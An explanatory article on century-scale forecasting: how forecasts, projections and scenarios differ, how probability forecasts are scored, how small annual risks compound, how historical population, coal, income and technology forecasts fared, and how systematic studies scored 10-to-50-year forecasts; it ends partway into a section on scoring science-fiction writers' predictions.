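# Forecasting the world 150 years ahead: the record, the reasons for failure and the methods that remain

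## What is a 150-year forecast, and how can it be judged?

Long-range forecasting means predicting what the world will be like ten or more years from now. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. Demographers, engineers and defence planners routinely work with horizons of 10 to 50 years. Century-scale forecasts, with horizons of 100 years or more, are rarer, and almost nobody who makes one lives to learn the result. A forecast made in 2026 with a horizon of 150 years is about 2176. For comparison, a careful person making a 150-year forecast in 1876 would have had to foresee the world of 2026.

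### From 1876 to 2026

The six great powers in 1876 were Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy, all of them European. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) counts an entity as a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and both Britain and France kept diplomatic missions there, because most other governments followed those two. By 2026 Austria-Hungary had been gone for more than a century, the United States and China were the strongest powers, and India, a British possession in 1876, had the largest population of any country.

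Telegraph cables already linked the main trading nations, but messages were expensive. The U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* reports that from December 1867, even after the company had halved its rates, a message from New York to London cost $25 in gold for ten words of no more than five letters each. A year earlier, the State Department's cable bill for one month had equalled the president's yearly salary, and most of it was for a single coded dispatch to Paris. The UN's agency for digital technologies estimates that in 2026, 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, and 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone (ITU, 2026).

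Most of the world's energy still came from burning wood and other plant matter, which the Encyclopédie de l'énergie ranks as the most widely used source throughout the nineteenth century. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* puts its share at just over half as late as 1900 and about 5% today. Such changes have usually taken decades or even a century, but Our World in Data gives British electricity as an exception. Coal's share there fell from nearly two thirds in 1990 to around 1% thirty years later.

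In 1876, doctors had one vaccine in wide use, against smallpox. Robert Koch published his work on the anthrax bacillus that year, early proof that a specific microbe causes a specific disease, but many physicians still doubted that germs caused disease. Antibiotics and insulin were decades away.

Ciphers were often homemade. During the disputed presidential election of 1876, Democratic agents in Oregon telegraphed New York about buying an elector's vote and hid the text with a pocket dictionary. The recipient looked up each word, went forward eight columns (four pages) and took the word in the same position. One telegram of 1 December began "Heed scantiness cramp emerge". The U.S. Department of Defense recounts that by February 1877, less than three months later, newspapers had printed its meaning, and an oil merchant's agent who had worked out the system was decoding telegrams in front of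 a Senate committee. In 2026 ordinary phones encrypt messages automatically, and the secrecy depends on a calculation that would take any attacker too long, which cryptographers call computational security.

A forecaster in 1876 could have predicted part of this by trend extrapolation, which means extending a past rate or curve into the future. Cable rates were falling and coal was gaining on wood. Extrapolation would not have led to the mobile phone, which depends on radio waves, because nobody had yet produced and detected them on purpose. Nobody could even have asked "will anyone use a nuclear weapon before 2026?", because Henri Becquerel did not discover radioactivity until 1896. Long-term planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a situation or the probabilities in it. People in 1876 were in that position for much of what separates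 their world from that of 2026.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Statements about the distant future come in several kinds, and judging one fairly requires knowing which kind it is. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise by 55 percent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was less than 5 percent too high.

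A projection is a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, not a claim that they will hold. Suppose the world's population, about 8.3 billion in 2026, grew by 55% every 25 years. After six such periods, in 2176, it would be 8.3 × 1.55⁶, or about 115 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody should expect a population that large. It would be unfair to mark the projection wrong in 2176, because it only states what that growth rate implies.

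A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. For example, a scenario might describe a 2176 in which most long-distance trade has ended and each continent makes its own machines. Planners use scenarios to test whether a plan would survive in such a future. No outcome can prove a single scenario right or wrong. Readers often mistake one kind of statement for another, especially when a newspaper prints a projection without its assumptions, and many supposedly failed prophecies are projections that were misread as forecasts.

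### Scoring a probability

A serious forecast of an uncertain event includes a probability, so it cannot be judged only by whether the event happens. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance may be right about the chance even if the event does not happen.

Probability forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who states 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than that.

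Under this score, a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she really believes. Suppose she believes the chance is 90%. If she says so, her expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, which is slightly worse, and if she hedges and says 50%, it is 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

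A single score means little, but over many forecasts a judge can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave 90%, about nine in ten should have happened. Good calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it with little effort by looking up the base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable cases, and repeating it every time.

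*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Of the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon, five came true, a base rate of 12%. A forecaster who knew that rate in advance and answered 12% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.105, without being able to tell that Pakistan was a likelier candidate than Sweden. The base rate also depends on which countries are counted as comparable. If the questions had covered every country, including Iceland and Fiji, the rate would have fallen towards zero and everyone's score would have looked excellent.

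The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities given to rare disasters, a weakness that matters over long horizons. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, although the first forecaster thought it ten times as likely. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what occurred, separates them more sharply, at 4.6 and 6.9. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it when the aim is to keep forecasters from dismissing cataclysms.

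### Small risks over 150 years

Many questions about the far future concern whether an event, such as a war or the collapse of a state, will happen before a certain date. A useful approach is to start with the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that something still existing ends or changes) and use it to calculate the cumulative risk (the chance that the event happens at least once in the period).

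Call the yearly chance p. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through T years it is (1 − p)^T. Whatever remains is the chance that the event happens at least once:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Period | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 4.9% |
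| 100 years | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 150 years | 77.9% | 13.9% |

A danger with a 1% chance of striking each year looks negligible in any given year, but it will probably strike within a century, and the chance that it strikes within 150 years is about 78%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the 150-year figure is about 14%. Whether the event is likely therefore depends on which yearly risk is right, and for an event that has seldom or never happened, we can rarely tell from history.

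People who work out long-term risks in their heads tend to make one of three mistakes. Some add the annual risks, which turns 1% a year into 150% over 150 years. (Adding does little harm when the total is small. At 0.1% a year, it gives 15% over 150 years, close to the correct 13.9%.) Others average the annual risks, which leaves the risk for the whole period at 1%. Others raise the figure for a longer period, but not by enough. If the danger stays constant, a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over twenty-five. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who began with a five-year risk of 10% or more gave long-range figures below what the formula implied. The forecasters may have expected the danger to fade, in which case the formula would not apply, but the researchers think that a poor explanation for the years they studied.

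The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is safe over 150 years, because wars come in clusters and technologies change the odds. When the yearly rate is uncertain, the correct method is to compound each possible rate first and then average the results. If a forecaster thinks rates of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, the risk over 150 years is 78% or 14%, which averages to 46%. Averaging the rates first gives 0.55% a year, which compounds to 56% and overstates the risk.

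### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Scoring past long-range forecasts is difficult, even with these tools. Muehlhauser tried to do it for horizons of ten years or more, to see how accurate people had been, and produced little more than a list of reasons for the difficulty.

Much of the difficulty in judging forecasts comes from vague wording. Anyone can check the 1980 population forecast, because it gives a number and a year. The 1964 forecast that in 2000 "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available" is harder to judge. It was false if it meant a universal vaccine, but true, and a fairly safe prediction, if it meant that health services would vaccinate many people against several common diseases. Muehlhauser adds a third reading, a single vaccine against several pathogens. The forecaster may not have had any one of these meanings in mind. Long horizons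 make the problem worse, because forecasters have to describe things that don't yet have settled terms or measures.

One remedy is to name a judge in advance and forecast the judge's verdict. The forecasting website Metaculus did this for a question about whether inventors of a supposed new nuclear process would produce convincing evidence by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would settle any disagreement. This takes a lot of effort even for a forecast of a few years. Over 150 years, the judge would have to be an institution, and forecasters would first have to predict whether it would survive.

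Even a clearly worded forecast is hard to judge without reliable data. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. Although it looked only 33 years ahead, and the United States has a regular census, the researchers who tried to check it for Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15.

A checker can also misread a precise forecast. In 1978, a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual share was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the checkers marked the forecast wrong because they treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

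Old forecasts also seldom state how confident the forecaster was. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%, so she can't be judged without that number. Words like "likely" are a poor substitute. In a note to Open Philanthropy's edition of the review, Muehlhauser repeats a story about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. The military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have thought the odds were much better.

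A long run of correct forecasts proves little if the forecasts were easy to get right. Judging the record requires a baseline, the score a simple method would have earned on the same questions. The natural baselines are a straight extension of the previous trend or a poll of educated people at the time, but hardly any of the old exercises kept either. Random guessing can serve as a minimum standard when each question has a fixed set of answers, but old forecasts rarely took that form.

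The last main obstacle is that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that many exercises had no concrete plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, neither the forecasters nor the funders of even the most prominent studies ever checked them. Few exercises had forecasters compete on the same questions. Even with reliable accuracy scores, he doubts how much such studies could explain, because almost none were experiments that could separate the effect of a method from the skill of the person using it.

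Researchers can fix some of these faults by writing more precise questions, asking for probabilities and recording a baseline, and some collections of old forecasts are good enough to score in part. But researchers can't avoid the long wait for results. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 people for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Unless someone uses one sooner, nobody can score the 100-year forecasts until 2097.

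## What became of forecasts made a century or more in advance?

A forecast made a century or more ahead can be checked in 2026 only if it dates from 1926 or earlier. Many such forecasts exist, but almost none came with a probability. Forecasts of the US population are the fairest test, because the country has held a census every ten years since 1790.

### The population of the United States

In *Calculations on American population* (1775), Edward Wigglesworth, a professor of divinity at Harvard, assumed that the number of colonists would keep doubling every 25 years. He started from 2.5 million people, so eight doublings would bring the population to 640 million in 1975, as the statistician Peter Pflaumer calculates in *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*. The actual figure was under 220 million. Another doubling would give 1,280 million in 2000, when the census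 counted 281 million.

The rule worked for a long time, though. It gives populations of 5 million for 1800, 20 million for 1850 and 80 million for 1900, and the censuses found 5.3, 23.2 and 76 million. Wigglesworth's forecast was off by only about 5% after 125 years, but by a factor of two 50 years later.

A London magazine used the same doubling in 1776, and American Heritage's *Brave New (crowded) World* reprints the result. The magazine forecast 64 million people for 1892, which was very close to the actual population, and 256 million for 1942, which was nearly twice the actual population. The writer expected the forecast to fail eventually, though he didn't know when. He thought settlers would end up too far from fresh land, and that "vast luxury and debauchery" in great cities would slow the increase.

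Later forecasters tried to build the slowdown into the curve. Henry Pritchett, an astronomer who became president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fitted a cubic, an equation with terms for time, time squared and time cubed. In 1900 he put the US population in 2000 at 385.9 million, 37% too high. James Stevens, a physicist at the University of Maine, left out the cubed term in papers of 1900 and 1910. His parabola gave 287.8 million for 2000, about 2% too high. Neither equation has an upper limit, and Pritchett's gives 40.9 billion Americans in 2900, about five times the world's population in 2026.

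In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed chose a curve that levels off. In a logistic curve, a population y grows at the rate r × (1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling, so growth slows as the remaining room shrinks. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the equation fitted to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. With x as the number of years since 1780, it is:

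population in millions = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.0313x))

This curve reaches half its ceiling, the point of fastest growth in absolute numbers, in 1914. The data stopped in 1910, so Pearl and Reed had to infer where the population would level off before it had begun to do so.

The forecast was accurate at first, 1.6% too high for 1920 and a quarter of a percent too low for 1930. For 1940 it was 3.7% too high, and Pearl and colleagues fitted a second curve that included the new censuses. This lowered the ceiling to 184 million and the forecast for 2000 from 184.7 million to 174.3 million. They found that both curves fitted the past very well and declined to say which would do better in 1950. The population passed both ceilings in the 1960s, so the revision had made the forecast for 2000 less accurate.

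Pearl and colleagues had made their curve conditional on nothing "serious or cataclysmic" altering the circumstances in which the population grew. That makes it look more like a projection than a forecast. But they didn't list in advance which changes would count, so any miss can be blamed on changed circumstances.

Professional demographers of the period were no more accurate, because they expected the low birth rates of the 1930s to last and did not foresee the baby boom. In 1945 Frank Notestein, who directed Princeton's population research office, suggested that North America would have 176 million people in 2000 (Wyman 2003, *The Projection Problem*). The actual population was about 306 million.

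### Many curves through one past

Pflaumer later fitted five kinds of curve to the censuses from 1790 to 2010. One, the Gompertz curve, levels off like a logistic but much more gradually. The first two columns of figures below are his, in millions. The last extends his equations to 2176.

| Curve | 2050 | 2100 | 2176 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 385 | 444 | 480 |
| Gompertz | 425 | 579 | 800 |
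| Parabola | 431 | 618 | 970 |
| Cubic | 444 | 656 | 1,080 |
| Exponential | 566 | 1,119 | 3,160 |

Pflaumer rejects the exponential and logistic curves because neither matches how growth rates declined. The other three curves fit the past closely. The parabola accounts for 99.91% of the variation in the census figures and the cubic for 99.93%, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other. The three curves are within 5% of one another in 2050, but by 2176 the highest is 35% above the lowest. All three may well be too high. The US Census Bureau projected in 2023 that the population would peak at about 370 million around 2080.

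Pflaumer makes the best case that Stevens was skilled and did not just happen to choose the right curve. He refitted the curves at each census from 1890 to 2000, using only the data available by then, and checked their predictions. The parabola predicted better than the others from nearly every starting year. Its typical error was 0.16 percentage points of annual growth, compared with 0.22 for the cubic and 0.39 for assuming that the last decade's growth rate would continue. The parabola's shape also makes some sense. Each decade adds more people than the one before, by a constant amount, while the percentage growth rate falls, and the United States population grew roughly that way.

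But the same tests show a good deal of luck. The refitted parabola missed by 0.013 percentage points a year (1.3% in total) over 100 years, but by 0.303 points a year (3% in total) over ten. A method that does worse over a decade than over a century hasn't followed the actual course of growth. Parabolas fitted in 1930 came out too high and those fitted in 1950 too low, and over a century such errors largely cancelled. The 100-year result also rests on just three forecasts, for 1990, 2000 and 2010, which cover mostly the same decades. Stevens chose a sensible shape, which protected him from an error as large as Wigglesworth's, but he came within 2% by luck.

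The luck is plainer in Elkanah Watson's 1815 forecast. According to the Michigan Argus' *Our Future Population*, Watson expected 100 million people in 1900. After that he assumed slower growth, by a third in each of the next two twenty-year periods, a third over the following thirty years and then a fifth, to reach 283 million in 2000. That was within 1% of the actual figure, 185 years ahead. But his figures for 1900 and 1940 were both about 30% too high. The population then grew much faster than he expected and caught up with his forecast by 2000.

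### Watkins's list for 2000

In the December 1900 Ladies' Home Journal, John Elfreth Watkins Jr. tried to describe a whole society a hundred years ahead, not just a single number such as its population. He wrote that he had asked leading figures in American science and learning to forecast their own fields, but he named none of them. The article has 28 headed entries, most with several predictions. The table sorts the main predictions by subject.

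| Subject | Right, or nearly | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Colour photographs sent from any distance; live pictures from abroad; wireless telephones; calls connected without an operator | Very little |
| Transport and energy | Cars replace horses; air-conditioned trains; homes without coal fires | Parcels by pneumatic tube to every home; ships that dive under storms; airships unable to compete for passengers |
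| War | Armoured vehicles; submarines that stay down for days; photography from the air | Fleets of airships hidden in their own smoke |
| Medicine | Doctors see and photograph the beating heart | Most drugs delivered through the skin by electric current |
| Plants and animals | Fresh fruit in winter from the southern hemisphere; crops under glass | No mosquitoes, rats or wild animals; peas as large as beets |
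| Society | Taller people; free school lunches for poor children | Phonetic spelling; free university for all; no building in city blocks |
| Politics | None | Nicaragua and Mexico join the United States |

Technology predictions did best, especially those about communications, which led by a wide margin. Watkins predicted that people would be able to "telephone to China quite as readily" as they then telephoned from New York to Brooklyn. Social predictions had mixed results. Later writers like to quote one of them, "There will be No C, X or Q in our every-day alphabet". The only political prediction failed completely, but a single entry is weak evidence. An older political forecast also failed. The historian Arthur Schlesinger notes in *Casting the National Horoscope* that Adam Smith thought the seat of the British Empire would move to America in "little more than a century". Smith published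 that forecast in 1776.

Most of the successful forecasts were about things that already existed in some working form. Watkins pointed out that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances. X-rays were five years old, and cars, telephones and submarines were all in use. His sources had only to suppose that these things would become better and cheaper. They had no such starting point for giant peas or the extermination of the mosquito. In politics they did have a trend to extend, since the United States had just taken Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain and annexed Hawaii, but this expansion soon stopped.

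How accurate Watkins's list looks depends on who checks it. He predicted a two-day crossing to England, which Scientific American's *Remembrance of Things Future* marks "close enough" because a flight takes about six hours. But Watkins meant an electric ship gliding on a film of air, and he had written that airships "will not successfully compete with surface cars and water vessels". He foresaw the speed but not the technology, and his prediction about coal has the same fault. Americans did stop heating and cooking with coal, but Watkins expected water power to replace it. In 2000 coal still generated about half of American electricity, and hydroelectric dams about 7%.

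He forecast a population of 350 to 500 million for "America and its possessions", which The Saturday Evening Post counts as too high but in the right direction. But he also expected Mexico to have joined, and with Mexico's population of about 98 million in 2000, the enlarged country would have fallen inside his range. His lifespan forecast was too low. He expected Americans to live 50 years "instead of thirty-five", while The Saturday Evening Post gives life expectancy as 77 years in 2000. It gives 47.8 years for 1900, so his figure for his own time seems to have been too low as well.

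Watkins foresaw guns that could destroy whole cities from 25 miles away, so the Saturday Evening Post is wrong to say that every one of his predictions was an improvement. He also left out a great deal, and judging a forecaster only on the predictions he made makes him look better than he was. Nothing in Watkins's list corresponds to the computer, the nuclear weapon or the antibiotic, and he did not mention a world war.

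### Jevons on coal

Watkins's sources expected coal to grow steadily scarcer and dearer. The economist William Stanley Jevons, who later challenged his readers to factor a ten-digit number, had made that fear famous in *The Coal Question* (1865). British coal use had been growing by about 3.5% a year. Starting from 83.6 million tons in 1861, Jevons calculated what would follow if that continued for a century:

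83.6 × 1.035¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2,607 million tons in 1961

If its growth continued, Britain's coal consumption would total more than 100 billion tons over 110 years. A geological survey had estimated that Britain had about 83 billion tons of minable coal. Jevons concluded that the growth had to stop, that Britain would feel the effects within a century, and that countries with more coal, above all the United States, would overtake it in industry. He argued that more efficient engines would not help, because they make power cheaper, so people find more uses for it and burn more coal than before. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

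In 1961 Britain burned roughly 200 million tons of coal, about a thirteenth of the amount Jevons had projected. He made that projection to show that it could not come true. He forecast that growth would end, and it did when British coal output peaked in 1913. By then the United States had also overtaken Britain.

Jevons was right that growth in coal use could not continue, but wrong about the reason and about what would follow. He had considered petroleum and dismissed it as scarcer and less certain than coal. Oil and gas then replaced coal in many uses, followed by nuclear and wind power. Britain closed its last deep coal mine in 2015 and its last coal-fired power station in 2024, with much of its coal still in the ground. Jevons had also assumed that growth in national prosperity would have to slow along with coal use, but Britain in 2026 is several times richer per person than in 1865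 and burns almost no coal.

### Keynes on income and leisure

John Maynard Keynes made an optimistic forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), when the Depression had made most people gloomy. He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He also suggested that people would work only about fifteen hours a week, mainly out of habit.

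Keynes based his 1930 income forecast on compound growth. A fourfold rise over a century needs growth of 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise needs 2.1%. Four years before the deadline, output per person after inflation is between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain. In the United States it is roughly six to eight times, depending on the price adjustment. Both countries are within his forecast range of four to eight times.

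The usual working week in both countries was close to 48 hours just before the Depression. American employees in private firms now average about 34, a fall less than half as large as Keynes expected. His defenders can point out that people also spend longer in education and retirement and less time on housework, so the drop over a whole life is larger than the weekly figure suggests. Still, hardly anyone in mid-career works fifteen hours a week by choice.

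Keynes separated needs that we feel whatever our neighbours have from needs that we feel only because we want to be ahead of them. He allowed that the second kind might have no limit, but he expected the first kind to matter more. His forecast of income required only that an average growth rate persist, while his forecast of working hours required a guess about what people would do with the money. No past trend could settle that question, because no society had ever been so rich.

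Keynes also made his 1930 forecast conditional on no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since 1930, but his income forecast still came true. A forecast can come true even when its conditions fail, so broken conditions may not be enough to explain why Pearl and Reed's curve failed.

### Famous hits and famous failures

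All these forecasts are well known because people reprint old predictions that were uncannily right or funny and forget the unremarkable ones. They therefore provide little evidence of how good century-scale forecasting usually is.

How accurate Watson's forecast looked depended on when it was checked. The Michigan Argus praised its "remarkable coincidence" with five censuses in a row, up to 1860, when he was only about 1% out. The 1870 census found 38.6 million people against his 42.3 million, and the gap kept widening. Schlesinger reports that Ezra Stiles, a president of Yale, also came close. In 1783 he forecast 50 million Americans for 1876, a figure the country reached only four years late. Stiles also predicted that Americans would outnumber the Chinese before the Second Coming, which he expected around 2500.

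A few forecasts are bound to be accurate by chance. Suppose forecasters with no knowledge each picked a population for 2000 between 150 million and 1,280 million, with every equal percentage step equally likely. Each would have about a 2.8% chance of landing within 3% of the truth. With twenty such forecasters, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43%. With a hundred it is 94%, and the accurate forecast would then be written about.

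Reports of failed forecasts can be even less reliable, because some of the forecasts may never have been made. In the popular story of the "great horse manure crisis", *The Times* of London warned in 1894 that within fifty years manure would lie nine feet deep in the city's streets. Searches of the newspaper's archive have found no such article. Horses did foul Victorian cities badly, but the story of the forecast is too doubtful to count as evidence about forecasting.

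In 1870 the American writer L. P. Brockett estimated that the United States would need 97 million horses and 14 million mules in 1970. The actual numbers were about 3.5 million and 100,000. Brockett expected a new source of power for trains and carriages but didn't foresee that it would reduce the need for horses. Thirty years later, Watkins correctly predicted the horse's decline.

The best protection against this kind of selection is a list made before the answer was known, such as the one Schlesinger published in 1945. His table has five forecasts of the American population in 2000, published between 1775 and 1900: Wigglesworth's 1,280 million, Watson's 283 to 300 million, Pritchett's 385.9 million, one of 703 million and one of 600 to 700 million. All five were too high, and the median forecast was more than double the actual population. Even this list is not a fair sample, because it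 includes only forecasts that Schlesinger found and that someone had thought worth printing, in a country proud of its growth. A reader in 1945 could not have corrected for the bias by lowering every forecast, because the newest ones in his tables, from the 1930s, were too low. Government planners at that time expected the population to start shrinking in the 1980s.

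## How accurate are forecasts of 10 to 50 years when they are scored systematically?

Researchers can avoid part of this selection by scoring every checkable forecast in a document. Several groups have done this for horizons of 10 to 50 years. The share of forecasts they judged correct ranges from 3% to 89%. Differences in the forecasters' skill explain only part of that range, and the rest comes from which forecasts the scorers chose and what they counted as correct.

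### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright had a panel of eight judges check the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), and *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the procedure. The judges came from a range of sciences and had worked in industry and in universities. Each worked alone and marked every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("okay") meant a good one that had come true. The other marks were 3 ("not yet"), 4 ("oops") and 5 ("what?", as in "what were they thinking?"). About 45% of the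 forecasts had an average mark of 2 or lower, which counted as a pass.

That pass mark is stricter than it looks. If seven judges said "okay" and the eighth said "not yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail.

The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Two of the four worst concerned human hibernation. The other two were excavation and mining with nuclear explosives and a cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication had come true, compared with about half at most in any other field, including health and aerospace.

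Kahn and Wiener had expected a much higher score. They said they would probably endorse 90 to 95% of the list, which could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen, or only that they thought each of those had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or chances of about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have thought everything on the main list was more than 83% likely. If they had given each item an 83% chance, and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.17² + 0.55 × 0.83², or 0.39. At 90% it would be 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

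Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser accepts this defence for their broad descriptions of the world in 2000, which they thought improbable, but not for the list they labelled very likely. He is less sure whether 45% is a good result, because nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same hundred innovations for comparison.

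### Forecasts with a date

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, relied less on judges' impressions. Each forecast in their collection named a year for a technical event, and it succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. A ten-year forecast made in 1990, for example, would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, about 38% of the forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at horizons of 11 to 20 years. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues had removed longer forecasts as outliers.

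*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to a broader collection and got a very different result. Open Philanthropy chose 17 reports on technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources, one of which had no forecasts of its own. The other 16 contained 761 usable forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and Mullins's team established what had happened for 435 of them. Of those, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate hardly changed with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% at 21 to 36 years.

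Mullins had also worked on the 2013 study, and both studies used the same rule. The gap between their results most likely comes from the choice of documents. Open Philanthropy had picked reports partly for their analytical rigour, and even among those the success rate varied widely. In one NASA report, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, compared with 11 of 61 in a 1964 study from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. The wider range of subjects can't explain the gap, because Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. Neither Mullins's study nor the 2013 one covered enough documents to show how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens.

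The 30% rule may also make a decline in skill harder to see. It allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a 30-year forecast to miss by nine, so the window for success grows from six years to 18. Mullins estimated that blind guesses would succeed 21% of the time on average for horizons of one to 36 years, assuming that the event could fall anywhere in a 59-year range. On the same assumption, a guess would succeed 10% of the time (6/59) at ten years and 31% of the time (18/59) at 30 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore beat guessing by 24 percentage points, while 30-year forecasts with a success rate of 36% would beat it by only five. These figures are rough because the 59-year range is arbitrary, but the success rate under this rule could stay flat even if skill fell sharply.

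In Mullins's final sample, forecasts that came from asking experts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, and the test showed only that this shortfall could be chance. The statistics therefore don't support Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method did better than guessing.

The ranking of methods is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on two sources. Extending trends in data succeeded 48% of the time, but half of those successes came from one NASA report. Without that report, the method succeeded 19 times out of 52, or 37%, about the same as mathematical models. Expert forecasts did badly, but nearly all of them came from one RAND study. Economic forecasts did worst, at 19%, against 41% for population, and this result is firmer.

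Mullins's team could not check 326 of the forecasts. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of these had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but forecasts that are hard to check may well have a different success rate from the rest.

Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that events came early about as often as they came late. Mullins's result doesn't rule out chronic optimism among forecasters, because Mullins could calculate a timing error only for the 236 events that had already happened. The remaining forecasts include many whose events had still not happened by 2018, and the dates forecast for those were all too early, if the events ever happen.

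### Weapons for 2020

The highest scores come from military technology. Kott and Perconti, both at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 that were made in the 1990s. They came from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the papers of an Army study group and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A technology counted as real if a finished system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally.

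The average mark was 0.76. Of the statements, 81% got at least half marks and 89% pointed to a promising and active line of research. The last measure is so lenient that a forecast of commercial fusion power would have passed it in any decade since the 1950s.

Several choices also pushed up the other figures. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, which is reasonable, but nobody rated how hard the remaining ones were. One of the 81 forecasts was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, although Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. However, when a writer had said that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti turned this into a flat claim that it would be, which worked against the forecaster.

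Kott and Perconti think the most serious limitation of their study is that they did not count technologies that nobody had forecast. An army could correctly forecast ten new weapons, score ten out of ten, and still be unprepared for an eleventh. None of the large collections measures this kind of miss. A much smaller exercise did at least include predictions that things would not happen. In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next 30 years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

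### The quarrel over individual futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Arb searched only their non-fiction, covering about a third of it, for predictions involving technology. Its scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

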